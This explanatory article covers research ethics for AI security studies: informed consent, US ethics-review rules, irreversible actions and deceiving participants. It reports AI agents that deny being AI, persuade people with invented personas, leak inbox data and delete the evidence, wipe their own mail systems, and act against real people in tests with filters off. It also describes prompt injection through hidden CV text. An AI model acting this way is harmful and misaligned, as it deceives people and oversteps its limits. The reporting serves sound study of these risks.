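# Protecting people and preventing lasting harm in AI security studies

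## What studies are these, and what makes them risky?

An AI security study looks for ways an AI system can fail or be used for harm, so that people can fix the problem or at least plan for it. Many studies need only a computer and a list of questions, and the worst result is a bad answer on a screen. Others expose people to a manipulative system, or let a system operate a machine, delete data or write to strangers, which can hurt people and cause damage that outlasts the study. Research ethics, which developed around experiments on people, and the safety practices of engineers and security testers are older traditions that can inform how these studies are run.

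Most of the systems in these studies run on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Its developers then train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A chatbot only produces text, while an AI agent is a language model with tools, such as a browser, an email account or the controls of a robot, and it plans and carries out a series of steps toward a goal. Developers add safeguards meant to keep the system from causing or assisting harm. Some safeguards come from training the model to refuse certain requests, and others are separate filters that block a message or end the session. In red teaming, people called red teamers attack a system on purpose to find out where it fails.

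### People facing an AI system

Some studies measure what an AI system does to people. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated part of a romance scam, a fraud in which criminals spend weeks befriending or courting a victim before steering them to a fake investment site. Twenty-two people, mostly from a university community, completed the study. For seven days they exchanged text messages with two partners, for at least fifteen minutes a day with each. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fraudulent site. The agent succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%. The sample is small, and the two partners recommended different apps, so the gap may partly reflect the apps as well as trust. The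 researchers had to deceive participants for a week about who was writing to them. An ethics board (a committee that reviews research on people before it starts) approved the deception.

Persuasion experiments measure how far an AI system can shift what people believe. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), an AI argued for conspiracy theories. Participants knew they were talking to an AI, and the consent form warned them that what they read might be inaccurate. Before leaving, participants who had seen the false claims went through a debriefing that corrected those claims.

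An uplift study measures how much AI help improves people's performance at a task, often a dangerous one. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the AI, and the difference in performance between the two groups is the uplift. The task can also be harmless. In Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), eight of the AI company's employees, none of them robotics experts, programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The four who could use Anthropic's model Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the four without it completed six. On the tasks that both teams finished, the Claude team took about half the time.

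### Systems that move things

Robots, vehicles, pump controllers and laboratory instruments all turn a computer's output into physical effects. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching an organisation to red-team robots, use the term "physical AI" for systems that act on the world with some autonomy and no human intermediary. Their examples of harm include a robot handing a knife to a toddler and laboratory equipment making and releasing a hazardous compound.

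Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, gave agents control of a robot arm and set them 36 tasks, each with a possible unsafe outcome. They ran the tasks in simulation, then repeated five of them, once each, on a real arm controlled by GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. All five runs ended in the harmful outcome. In three, the arm drew or wrote something offensive on a whiteboard. In one of the others, it rubbed a wet tissue over a bare computer memory module, and in the last it tipped a cup of water over one. The paper gives two versions of the water instruction, one to carry the cup along a path above the module and one to pour the water onto the board, so it is hard to tell whether the model missed a hazard or followed an order. Sun and Zhang treat the five runs as evidence that the risk is real and do not estimate a failure rate from them.

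Researchers do most of this work in simulation, partly because of cost but also because, as Alt and colleagues point out, nobody can ethically stage many unsafe scenarios with real machines. For example, *LEASH* (2026), a paper that proposes a safeguard for robots, evaluates it on RoboRisk, a set of safety tests with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical robot.

### Software agents whose actions last

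An agent that exists only as software can still do things that last, such as deleting a database, paying an invoice, messaging a customer or publishing code that other people install. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts, file storage and the ability to run commands. They ran each agent on its own isolated virtual machine and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break the agents over two weeks.

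One red teamer, who was not the agent's owner, told an agent a made-up password, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email containing the password. The agent had no tool for deleting a single message. She approved a more drastic step and then confirmed it, so the agent wiped its own local mail set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner had to reinstall the mail set-up by hand, and he found the message still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

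The test ran on isolated machines, but its effects reached beyond the laboratory. The next day the owner asked the agent to summarise the previous day and post about it, and the agent published its version on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Acquaintances outside the laboratory then told the researchers that a stranger's agent had reacted to the post by putting their agent on a list of "arrests".

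### Why a security study is riskier than a product test

An ordinary product test checks whether a product works under the conditions its maker expects, while a red teamer looks for conditions under which it fails. Shapira and colleagues explain that one concrete counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, whereas showing that it is robust takes a great deal of evidence. Red teamers therefore work most efficiently by creating conditions in which failure is likely.

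*RedVLA* (2026) did this with a real robot arm. The researchers first confirmed that the arm could pick up a cup, a carrot or a pear and place it on a bowl in more than 90% of attempts. They then deliberately created hazards by laying a knife on the object and standing cups in the arm's path. The arm grasped the knife in two of the three tasks and knocked over cups in two. Both arrangements produced unsafe behaviour in more than 80% of trials.

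Security studies also often run with safeguards switched off. Researchers do this to learn the most the model itself can do, or what a criminal might get out of it, since a test with every safeguard in place measures the protected system. The agent in the romance-scam study denied being an AI, although the developers of its underlying models had included safeguards that should have made it disclose this. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had disabled the developers' safety filters in a July 2026 test to measure maximum capability. During that test, agents made what the institute, in a report quoted by Willison (2026), called unsuccessful attempts against real people and organisations. Switching off a filter removes the protection that would ordinarily catch a mistake, during a test designed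 to provoke mistakes.

Product testers also cause damage on purpose, as when carmakers crash cars. But carmakers know roughly what damage a car can do when it hits a wall, whereas a red teamer often starts a test without knowing what the agent will try.

### When is an action irreversible?

An action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its effects before they cause harm. Judging this means asking whether anyone can restore the earlier state, who can, and whether they can do it in time.

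*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets similar conditions for exact restoration after a software agent has acted. A full record of the earlier state must exist, whoever took the action must already be able to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The paper places two further classes between full restoration and irreversibility: actions that a later step can compensate for at a known, limited cost, and actions whose recovery needs a human, an outside process or unlimited effort. The paper is a company preprint, and its ratings of particular tools are drafts. When one of its two authors rechecked 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, only 75 matched. The conditions do not depend on the ratings and are sounder than them.

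| Action | Can anyone restore the earlier state? | Who? | Before harm occurs? | Irreversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes a file from a machine with a saved copy | Yes, if the copy is complete and current | Anyone who holds the copy and may write to the machine | Yes, unless someone needed the file in the meantime | Usually not |
| An agent sends an email to a stranger | No; a correction only adds a second message | Nobody | No, if the harm lies in the stranger's reading it | Yes |
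| An agent publishes a software package and people download it | Only in part; taking down the original leaves the copies | The publisher for the original, each downloader for a copy | Not if the package is harmful and someone has already run it | Yes |
| A robot arm strikes a person's hand | The arm can move back; the hand may or may not heal | No operator; at best doctors and time | No, the blow is the harm | Yes |

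The email row is open to dispute. *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper on agents, says a later correction can make up for a sent email, as paying a cancellation fee can for a booked ticket. Waghmare and Sufi count any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if someone can delete the stored message. The stricter reading is safer for a security test because the stranger has still read the first email. The same logic applies to the package row, since restoring a file on one's own machine does not retract a release (*When Agents Act Unwatched*, 2026).

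It is easy to forget to ask who can restore the earlier state. In *Agents of Chaos*, the wiped mail set-up was recoverable, but the agent had cut off its own access and only the owner could rebuild it. If the owner had been away for a week, the mail would have stayed down until he returned.

All of these answers depend on the surroundings as well as the action. The same deletion would be final on a machine without a saved copy, and the same swing of the arm would hit nothing over an empty bench. Even restoring a saved copy can destroy work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, then had a second writer change another paragraph. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work in every case. They also closed browser tabs that held unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored the text in a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari,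 and none of the three recovered text from an editor with formatting. The browsers ran under different settings, so the browser may not be the cause. Still, the same action was recoverable on one computer and not on another, and a label on "close tab" would not have predicted which.

Designers can make some tests safer by changing the objects involved. For real-robot trials in *HazardArena* (2026), the researchers disconnected a power strip from the mains, used a soft mannequin in place of a baby and left a cigarette unlit. The robot could still make the wrong movement, but it could no longer electrocute, injure or burn anyone.

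### Two requirements, and why a study needs both

Researchers must protect the people a study puts at risk and, where possible, ask them first. They usually do this by getting informed consent, a voluntary agreement that a person gives after learning what the study involves and what the risks are. Consent is not always possible, because a study can also affect bystanders, meaning people or organisations who never agreed to take part and whom the researchers may be unable to name in advance. Anyone who runs a system that could do lasting harm must also confine it and have permission for what it does.

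A study involving robots can injure people even when everyone has agreed to take part. During Project Fetch, the team using Claude told its robot dog to move forward at one metre per second for five seconds, overlooking that the other team's table was less than five metres away. The robot ran at the people sitting there until the organiser grabbed it and switched it off. Nobody was hurt, but one of the eight volunteers could have been if the organiser had reacted more slowly.

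Confinement, by contrast, can keep harm from spreading but does not by itself protect participants. In the romance-scam study, the partners could send only text, with no links and no contact elsewhere, and the researchers used a harmless app in place of theft. Gressel and colleagues also screened participants for distress, monitored the chats and told everyone the truth at the end, and they report no adverse events. Even so, one participant remarked after the reveal, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." That may have been a passing shock or something worse. Without the screening and debriefing, the same technical limits would have contained the experiment just as well, but participants would have been treated much worse. The possible damage in a persuasion experiment is a false belief, which participants keep after the study unless someone corrects it.

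*ScrapeBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents obey the law when they scrape websites (collect their content automatically). Its small human study met both requirements with little effort. Participants gave informed consent, could withdraw without losing their pay, and read a debriefing at the end. They could not consent on behalf of the websites' owners, but the "scrape" button in their task only displayed a copy of a web page that the researchers had saved beforehand, so the study sent no automated traffic to those sites.

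## Which studies need ethics review, and who reviews them?

The researchers behind the romance-scam study took their plan to an ethics board before they deceived anyone. Whether a team must do this depends on the country, who funds the study, and whether the law counts the people affected by it as research subjects. The most detailed rules here are American, and Americans call such a board an institutional review board (IRB).

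### Belmont and Menlo

American research ethics grew out of abuses, above all the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to watch the disease develop. The Belmont Report, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (1979) published in the aftermath, sets out three principles. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot. This principle requires researchers to get informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and weighing any remaining risk against the benefits. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. A team that tested scam messages on care-home residents merely because they were easy to reach would violate this principle.

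Unlike doctors and psychologists, who usually meet the people they study, computer-security researchers may never meet the people at risk or even know how many there are. In *The Menlo Report*, Kenneally, Dittrich and colleagues (2012) adapted the Belmont Report to that situation, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They asked researchers to consider everyone the work could harm, including people who are not its subjects. For example, a researcher who runs live malware on his own machine to observe it has to weigh the risk that it could infect strangers' computers despite several layers of protection.

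The Menlo Report also added a fourth principle, respect for law and public interest. Researchers should find out which laws apply, be open about their methods and results, and take responsibility for what they do. This is a separate principle partly because an ethics board's approval doesn't make a study legal. For example, a board may waive consent even though a privacy or trespass law still requires it.

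The Menlo principles are not binding. EPIC (2012), a US privacy organisation, objected to this when the Department of Homeland Security sought comments, and urged the department to follow federal privacy laws instead of unenforceable principles. Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) report in *[Extended] Ethics in Computer Security Research* that the department has since archived the Menlo Report without replacing it. They reviewed all 1,154 papers from the four leading security conferences of 2024 and found that only 36 named the report, though 251 discussed something that fits its principles.

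### The Common Rule, question by question

The Common Rule (part 46 of title 45 of the US Code of Federal Regulations) put Belmont's principles into law. It works as a series of questions, and the answer to any of the first three can exclude a study from its requirements.

1. Is it research? The rule covers systematic investigations "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A firm that checks whether its own chatbot leaks passwords, fixes the leak and moves on is not doing research in this sense. If it wants to learn how chatbots in general leak passwords, it probably is.
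2. Does it involve a human subject, the legal term for a participant? This is a living person about whom the researcher obtains information by intervening or interacting, or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Tampering with someone's computer for research purposes can count as intervening. A person whom the study harms, but about whom nobody collects anything, is not a human subject.
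3. Is it exempt? The rule releases several kinds of low-risk research from most of its requirements, including many surveys and much reuse of existing data.
4. Is the risk minimal, meaning no greater than the risks of daily life or routine examinations? If so, and if the study is of a listed kind, an experienced board member can review it without the full committee. Riskier studies go to the committee, which must look at them again at least once a year.

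The most relevant exemption for experiments in which people use an AI system covers "benign behavioral interventions." The participants must be adults who agree beforehand, and researchers may collect only participants' spoken, written or typed responses and audio or video recordings of them. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to do significant lasting harm. The researcher must also have no reason to think participants will find it offensive or embarrassing. Finally, at least one of these conditions must hold: the records do not readily identify anyone, disclosing them would be harmless, or a board checks the privacy safeguards. Half an hour of solving puzzles with a chatbot would normally qualify.

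A study that deceives people about its nature or purpose loses the exemption unless they are told in advance that they will be unaware of its nature or purpose, or misled about it, and agree to take part on those terms. The researchers do not have to tell them what the deception is. A consent form that describes a scam experiment as a "study of texting habits", with no such warning, would not meet this condition.

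Even with the warning, the romance-scam study would not easily qualify. A week of daily conversation is not obviously brief, and researchers who build a false friendship have reason to expect that a participant will be upset when it ends. If an experiment exposes participants to arguments for conspiracy theories, whether it does lasting harm depends on how well the debriefing works, and the researchers may not know that until they have run the experiment.

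### Whom the rule leaves out

The Common Rule applies to research that US federal agencies conduct or support. Sri Ramulu and colleagues note that academic institutions generally require ethics board approval for research on people, whoever funds it. A company that funds its own study may need no outside review, although drug and medical-device trials have their own federal requirements and Maryland extends the federal protections to privately funded research. No general federal law requires a company to get board review before it tests a manipulative chatbot on volunteers.

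In 2014 a Facebook employee and two academics published an experiment that had altered the news feeds of almost 690,000 users to see whether they would pick up other people's emotions. Cornell University's board decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern, which acknowledged that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

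McKee (2023), who works at Google DeepMind, explains in *Human Participants in AI Research* why company research needs particular care. A task may serve the firm's commercial goals without being in the participants' interest, and the firm has far more money and legal help than they do. Companies may also ask participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and the legal language may frighten them out of reporting harm even where the agreement allows it.

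Some companies arrange review voluntarily. After the news-feed experiment, Facebook built an internal review process, and two of its employees published a description of it in 2016. A company can also pay an independent board or work with a university, whose board is then usually involved. Any of these is better than no review, but an internal reviewer works for the company that wants the study done, and a company that submits studies voluntarily can stop doing so.

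Britain and the European Union have much the same gap. UK law requires ethics approval for certain research, such as clinical trials of medicines, and universities and public funders require it for much of the rest. EU law also covers clinical trials, and EU research grants come with ethics checks, but most other research falls under national rules, which can be minimal. Besançon and Isenberg (2026), in *More Than 63% of IEEE VIS Research Liable to be Retracted?!*, recall that Inria, the French computing institute where both have worked, had no specific process until fairly recently. Europe differs most from the US federal rules in its data protection law, which binds companies as well as universities. A firm that records British or European participants' conversations has legal duties over the recordings even if no board reviews the study, but those duties would do little for someone hurt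 by the conversation itself.

### Guidance written for AI

SACHRP's *IRB Considerations on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Human Subjects Research* (2022) is non-binding advice to the US health secretary from the committee that counsels the department on research ethics. The committee interprets the first two questions of the Common Rule broadly. It considers gathering data to build an AI tool for use on new people to be research that deserves as much oversight as developing a diagnostic test. It also rejects the argument that a photograph collected from a website is not really "about" the person in it if it is used to model faces in general.

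The later questions then exclude most of this work. SACHRP expects the exemption for existing data to cover much AI research, and the rest to count as minimal risk and very likely qualify for a waiver of consent. Boards also tend to read the rule as barring them from considering harm to whole groups, such as profiling, which the committee regards as the most important harm of AI research. The committee concludes that much of this research is "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". It asked the secretary to re-examine what counts as identifiable and public.

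Nearly all of this advice is about data. It gives a board little help in judging a study that involves a week of conversation with a manipulative agent. On harm to outsiders, it mostly refers to an earlier recommendation.

June 2026 guidance from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) is narrower but has more force for the studies it covers. For any study on people that involves AI tools, AFRL requires the research team to document how its plan provides for the Department of War's ethical principles for AI. This includes exempt studies, so a team can no longer use an exemption to avoid questions about the AI. For studies that are not exempt, AFRL also wants written evidence that the board considered the study's scientific merit.

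Marymount University's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* page requires all research using either technology to go to its review board, whether or not it involves human subjects. The university expects most projects to qualify for exemption. The rule would cover an agent test that has no participants but could affect people outside the study. It would also cover low-risk work, such as a student project that sorts pictures of flowers.

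### What conferences ask, and what authors report

Researchers who submit papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, also fill in a checklist. One question asks whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks to them, and whether they obtained approval from an IRB or its equivalent. The guidelines allow for differences in requirements between countries and institutions, so researchers must answer the question, but the checklist does not require all of them to get approval.

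It also leaves authors to decide who counts as a participant, and they decide differently even when people do similar work, such as reading and judging text. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), outside raters scored a model's advice on fictional problems. A departmental ethics committee at Ben-Gurion University approved the study, and the raters signed a consent form and earned £9 an hour. For *ReasoningShield* (2025), experts labelled AI-generated and benchmark text for safety, and the authors answered that this was not human-subject research. For *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), two unpaid labmates assessed model outputs, and the authors considered formal review unnecessary.

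The risk in the last two may have been tiny, but people who label violent or abusive text for a living do similar work and can be harmed by it. Guidance from the Association for Computational Linguistics separates annotators from human subjects, while McKee argues that crowdworkers should count as human subjects because they would gain protection and oversight.

Security conferences have moved towards requiring authors to discuss ethics, rather than only advising them to. In 2024, none of the four conferences that Sri Ramulu and colleagues studied had this requirement. For its 2025 meeting, one of the four, USENIX Security, required an ethics discussion in every submission, published its own ethics guidelines and gave authors extra space for the discussion.

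McKee counted 304 NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022 that had collected data from people, and 163 of them reported independent ethics review. At AAAI, another large AI conference, 53 of 534 such papers from 2021 to 2023 did. A language model classified the papers, so the exact numbers may be off, but a few misread papers could not explain the difference between the two conferences.

Newer counts come from neighbouring fields. Of the 1,154 security papers from 2024, 116 involved people, and 99 of those mentioned approval by a board. In visualisation research, Besançon and Isenberg found 189 papers from 2024 and 2025 with human participants, of which only 26 reported both ethics approval and informed consent. The two results are not directly comparable, because reporting both is a stricter test than mentioning a board. A missing statement also does not prove that approval was missing. Publishers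 and institutions investigated some of Besançon and Isenberg's own papers over missing statements and cleared them.

### Four cases

Suppose a university team sends staff fake scam emails written by a language model and records who clicks. This is research with human subjects because the team wants to learn about phishing in general and is interacting with people and collecting information about them. The exemption for benign interventions doesn't apply, since the staff don't know about the study and haven't agreed to take part, so the board must review it. The board may well call the risk minimal, since anyone with an email address already gets real scams, and it could then consider waiving consent. If the university's IT department sent the same emails only to train staff, the exercise would probably not be research, and no board would review it.

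A firm that has employees attack its own model is usually testing a product and learning about the model, so the employees look like testers rather than participants. This changes when the firm studies the employees themselves, as Anthropic did in Project Fetch. Those volunteers were participants in the ordinary sense, whatever their status under the Common Rule. Consent is the weak point in both cases because it is awkward to refuse a manager's request. AFRL bars the chain of command from any part in recruiting staff for a study, a rule that a company could easily adopt.

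Researchers who download public chatbot conversations do not interact with the users, who may not be human subjects if the logs really are public. If a review board decides that they are, the exemption for existing data probably applies, because it covers publicly available information and information recorded in a way that does not readily identify anyone. Full review is unlikely. Yet people tell chatbots about their illnesses and divorces, and someone who shared a link with one friend may not think of the conversation as published. Kenneally and colleagues warn that data anyone can open may still fall outside a university's definition of public data if it contains identifying details, and they advise asking the board. Deleting names offers limited protection because combining datasets can reveal who people are.

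The rule fits worst when an agent under test may email strangers. Because the researchers are studying the agent, they collect no information about anyone if they discard the replies. The study then doesn't count as human-subjects research, even though a stranger may have read something false or frightening. If they keep and analyse the replies, the strangers may become human subjects who never consented. Whether a board has to review the test can therefore depend on what the researchers do with the replies, which makes no difference to what the strangers read. The Menlo principles take the strangers into account in both cases. A team planning such a test should follow those principles and show the plan to a board even if the law does not require it.

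### Slow boards and missing expertise

That advice only works if a board can help, which many computer scientists doubt. Sri Ramulu and colleagues report two complaints from earlier work, that review can be slow and expensive and that boards often lack the knowledge to judge security research. They add that slow review may not be typical of all boards. When it happens, it is a serious problem for AI studies because developers can replace a model within months, and a late approval may leave the team measuring a system that few people still use.

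Exemptions and single-reviewer decisions let harmless studies proceed without waiting for a committee. They work only if somebody sorts the studies quickly and correctly, which again requires expertise. A board that does not understand the technology can be too lenient as well as too strict. Kenneally and colleagues warned in 2012 that boards might wrongly exempt or fast-track risky computer research. In the Linux kernel patch study, where researchers experimented on a software project without its developers' consent, the IRB decided that the work involved no human subjects. Technical members or outside advisers would do more to prevent such mistakes than skipping review would. Kenneally and colleagues also hold researchers responsible for identifying the risks and explaining them to the board.

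Some security conferences have set up their own ethics committees. Their members know the field, but they review finished papers, after any harm from the research has happened.

There is some evidence that review before a study changes what researchers do. Besançon and Isenberg cite a study of a clinical trial at several hospitals, where review boards asked for changes to the logistics, the research process and the consent forms. Other work they cite found that boards' demands vary widely and that boards are unlikely to catch flaws in study design. Most of this evidence comes from medicine, so it is only a rough guide. It suggests that a board is most useful for a persuasion or scam experiment, where much depends on what participants learn and how the researchers treat them. An engineer who can inspect the set-up is better placed to judge whether an agent can reach the open internet. In nine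 of the 2024 security papers, the researchers reported that they had wanted a review but had no access to one.

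## What may participants be kept from knowing?

An ethics board that reviews a scam or persuasion experiment usually has to decide how much the researchers may hide. Full disclosure can spoil the experiment because people behave differently when they expect a scam. If a consent form announces a phishing email (a message that tries to trick the reader into opening a link or giving up a password), participants will inspect every message that week, and the researchers will learn only how well people spot scams they are expecting.

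Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, measured how warnings affected participants working with AI agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% of participants noticed anything odd when they got a single warning at the start, compared with 25% when an alert interrupted them at the suspicious moment.

Some questions can be studied without deception. For *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), researchers played people the opening seconds of scam phone calls and told them beforehand that some of the voices were synthetic and some were human. This works for testing whether people can hear the difference. It is hard to find out whether people would read out a bank code to the voice when they know the call is fake.

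### Withholding, misleading and not asking

The mildest form of concealment is incomplete disclosure, where researchers leave something out but tell participants nothing false. In *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (2026), older adults practised recognising online fraud in a simulation run by a language model. The researchers didn't mention the model when seeking consent because they feared it would influence people's reactions, but they explained it afterwards. Since they couldn't be sure what the model would write, a researcher sat with each participant, ready to end the session.

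Active deception means telling participants something untrue. Researchers can ask permission for it in advance, with a sentence such as "Some of what we tell you may be false, and we will explain at the end." Psychologists call this authorised deception. The Common Rule's exemption for benign interventions requires this permission.

A general warning like this may affect a study's results less than researchers fear. In 2010 the psychologists Andrea Martin and Joel Katz tested one in an experiment on placebo pain relief, and it did not weaken the placebo effect. A pain experiment is very different from a scam, but Li and colleagues found that only 24% of the participants who got the opening security notice noticed it, which suggests that a vague sentence in a consent form would not make many people wary.

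In a covert study, researchers experiment on people who have not agreed to take part in anything.

Many security experiments fall between authorised deception and covert study because people agree to take part but not to be misled. Gressel and colleagues report, for example, that the romance-scam participants consented to anonymised logging of their chats but not to the deception. In the United States, a review board can approve a non-exempt study of this kind only by changing the normal consent requirements, and the Common Rule limits when it may do so.

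### When a board may waive consent

Under section 46.116(f) of the Common Rule, a board may waive consent entirely, or let researchers leave out or alter some of the information that a consent form normally contains. All of these conditions must hold:

1. The research involves no more than minimal risk to the participants.
2. The researchers could not practicably carry out the research without the waiver or alteration.
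3. If the research uses identifiable private information, the researchers could not practicably do it with information that identifies nobody.
4. The waiver or alteration will not adversely affect the participants' rights and welfare.
5. Whenever appropriate, the researchers will give participants additional relevant information afterwards.

The waiver criterion that matters most for deception is whether the study could practicably be done without a waiver. The advisory committee SACHRP has said that convenience, cost and speed should not settle this on their own. A team should not get a waiver just because recruiting volunteers is tedious, but it has a better case if its result would be meaningless if participants knew the truth.

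### The r/changemyview experiment

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum that then had about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts posing as ordinary members to post more than 1,700 comments written by language models. The researchers told neither the users nor the moderators, although the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments.

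The team compared three kinds of comment. Some responded only to the post. Others were tailored to the poster, using another model's guesses at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A draft paper reported success rates of about 17%, 18% and 9% respectively, against about 3% for human commenters. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human figure came from ordinary forum activity rather than a randomly assigned group, and because the team later decided not to publish.

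The models made up personal backgrounds to be convincing. One account claimed to be a male victim of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The team also falsely told the models that the users had given informed consent.

An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the plan in April 2024. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. The moderators later said that the committee had reviewed arguments based on general values, but that the team then switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

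The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it was over, and the moderators told the community in April. The moderators said they would have refused if asked, and demanded that the university block publication. At first the university's committee replied that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. It issued a formal warning to the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before such experiments. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment deeply wrong, morally and legally, and said the company would make formal legal demands.

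In their defence, the researchers said nobody could test persuasion realistically on people who knew about the test. One of them had read every comment before it was posted, to keep out harmful ones. They argued that the study was low-risk and its benefits far outweighed the intrusion, because malicious actors could already use the same systems to manipulate elections or spread hatred.

The Common Rule does not govern a Swiss study of this kind, but its conditions are a useful test of that defence. The researchers have a point about the risk of much of what they posted. People come to the forum to have strangers argue with them, and one more argument about tipping poses no more risk than daily life. It is harder to call the risk minimal when an invented rape victim tries to change someone's mind about sexual violence, because the reader may be a real victim. Checking each comment by hand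 did not prevent this risk, since the checkers approved the invented victim's comments.

The claim that consent was impracticable is also weak. As the moderators pointed out, OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness with posts from the same forum, without posting anything there. Its evaluators compared model-written replies with human ones, which doesn't measure whether the original poster changes their mind, so the Zurich team could fairly say that their own study measured something different. But other researchers have since measured changes of mind in thousands of people who had agreed to take part.

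The condition about identifiable information applies only if posts under a pseudonym on a public forum count as private. If they do, the team needed them for the tailored comments, which had to refer to a particular person, but not for the other comments.

The experiment fell furthest short on participants' rights and on informing them afterwards. The forum had a rule that protected members from undisclosed AI, and the researchers broke it. The moderators made the general announcement weeks later, and someone who had awarded a delta to the trauma counsellor and then left the forum may never have seen it.

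### Studies that asked first

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, mainly through university flyers and mailing lists, and offered each a $5 gift card or a donation to charity. In the sign-up survey, the researchers told participants to expect targeted marketing emails, but did not mention phishing or say that they would record who opened a link. For two of the four groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person and used it to write them a tailored message.

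Of the people who got an ordinary scam email, 12% clicked. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for fully automated ones and 56% for AI emails that a person had adjusted. Each group had only about 25 people, so small differences between the last three rates are not meaningful, but all three are much higher than the rate for the ordinary email. After the study, the researchers fully debriefed all participants, with advice on phishing and on removing personal information from the web.

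"Marketing emails" is a false description, but a mild one, because participants still knew that strangers would use their details to send them persuasive messages. That is much closer to real consent than anything the Reddit users gave. Judging by the click rates, telling participants this much probably didn't ruin the experiment.

A year later, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested AI-written phishing on 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. The volunteers had agreed to "a behavioral study on emails", and each received one to three messages. Twelve (11%) clicked the link, which took them straight to a page explaining that they had taken part in a study. Heiding and Lermen think the real danger is higher, because people who knew about an email study and then received several messages within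 days may have been more careful than usual.

An explanation at the moment of the click is quick and probably memorable, but the paper describes no debriefing for the 96 people who did not click. Someone who believed the email offering free coffee at a charity event, but didn't want coffee, would not have seen the explanation behind the link. The stakes are also higher with these participants. One man who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam.

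In the study by Li and colleagues, run on a test platform called HAT-Lab, the participants' own AI assistants deceived them. The researchers recruited 303 people online and obtained their consent. Each participant did three of nine tasks with an AI agent's help, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email. Hidden attacks made the agents act against the participants' interests. One agent ranked an applicant too highly because of invisible text in a CV, and another leaked private details from an inbox and then deleted the evidence.

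Participants believed they were doing ordinary office tasks, and only 2.7% of those given the weakest warning correctly identified an attack. Everyone worked in a fresh, isolated workspace with prepared documents and a simulated inbox, so the attacks could not reach participants' own accounts. At the end, the researchers told everyone about the attacks and explained why they had hidden them.

The numbers are somewhat uncertain. The paper's method description lists 101, 103 and 99 people for the three kinds of warning, while its results tables list 183, 60 and 60. A sample questionnaire also discloses the manipulated text right after asking whether participants had noticed anything. If the researchers used it between tasks, participants would have been more alert to manipulation in the next one. Neither problem casts much doubt on the main finding that most people miss such attacks.

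In the largest of these studies, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the researchers withheld the least from participants. They recruited 6,923 people to discuss British policy questions or a charity donation by text, and did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a human. All the participants consented, and ethics reviewers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute approved the research. The human persuaders included championship debaters and professional fundraisers, with cash prizes for the best.

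The AI changed people's views more than any human group did, beating elite debaters by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. In the donation study, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than a comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave about 7 pence more. Withholding the partner's identity was enough to make the comparison fair, so nobody had to claim to be a rape victim.

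The article does not describe a debriefing, although it leaves the full procedures to a supplement. Even in this study there were false claims to correct, because some of the models got many facts wrong. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

### Is a covert field study ever justified?

People who sign up for experiments differ from people who don't. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own study, and also that paid conversations lasting a median of 14 minutes are hard to reproduce in ordinary life. A covert study avoids both problems. Social scientists have also used covert methods to expose wrongdoing that people would have hidden if asked for consent. To measure discrimination, for example, they send employers pairs of invented job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. An employer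 who knew about the test would treat both applicants equally during it.

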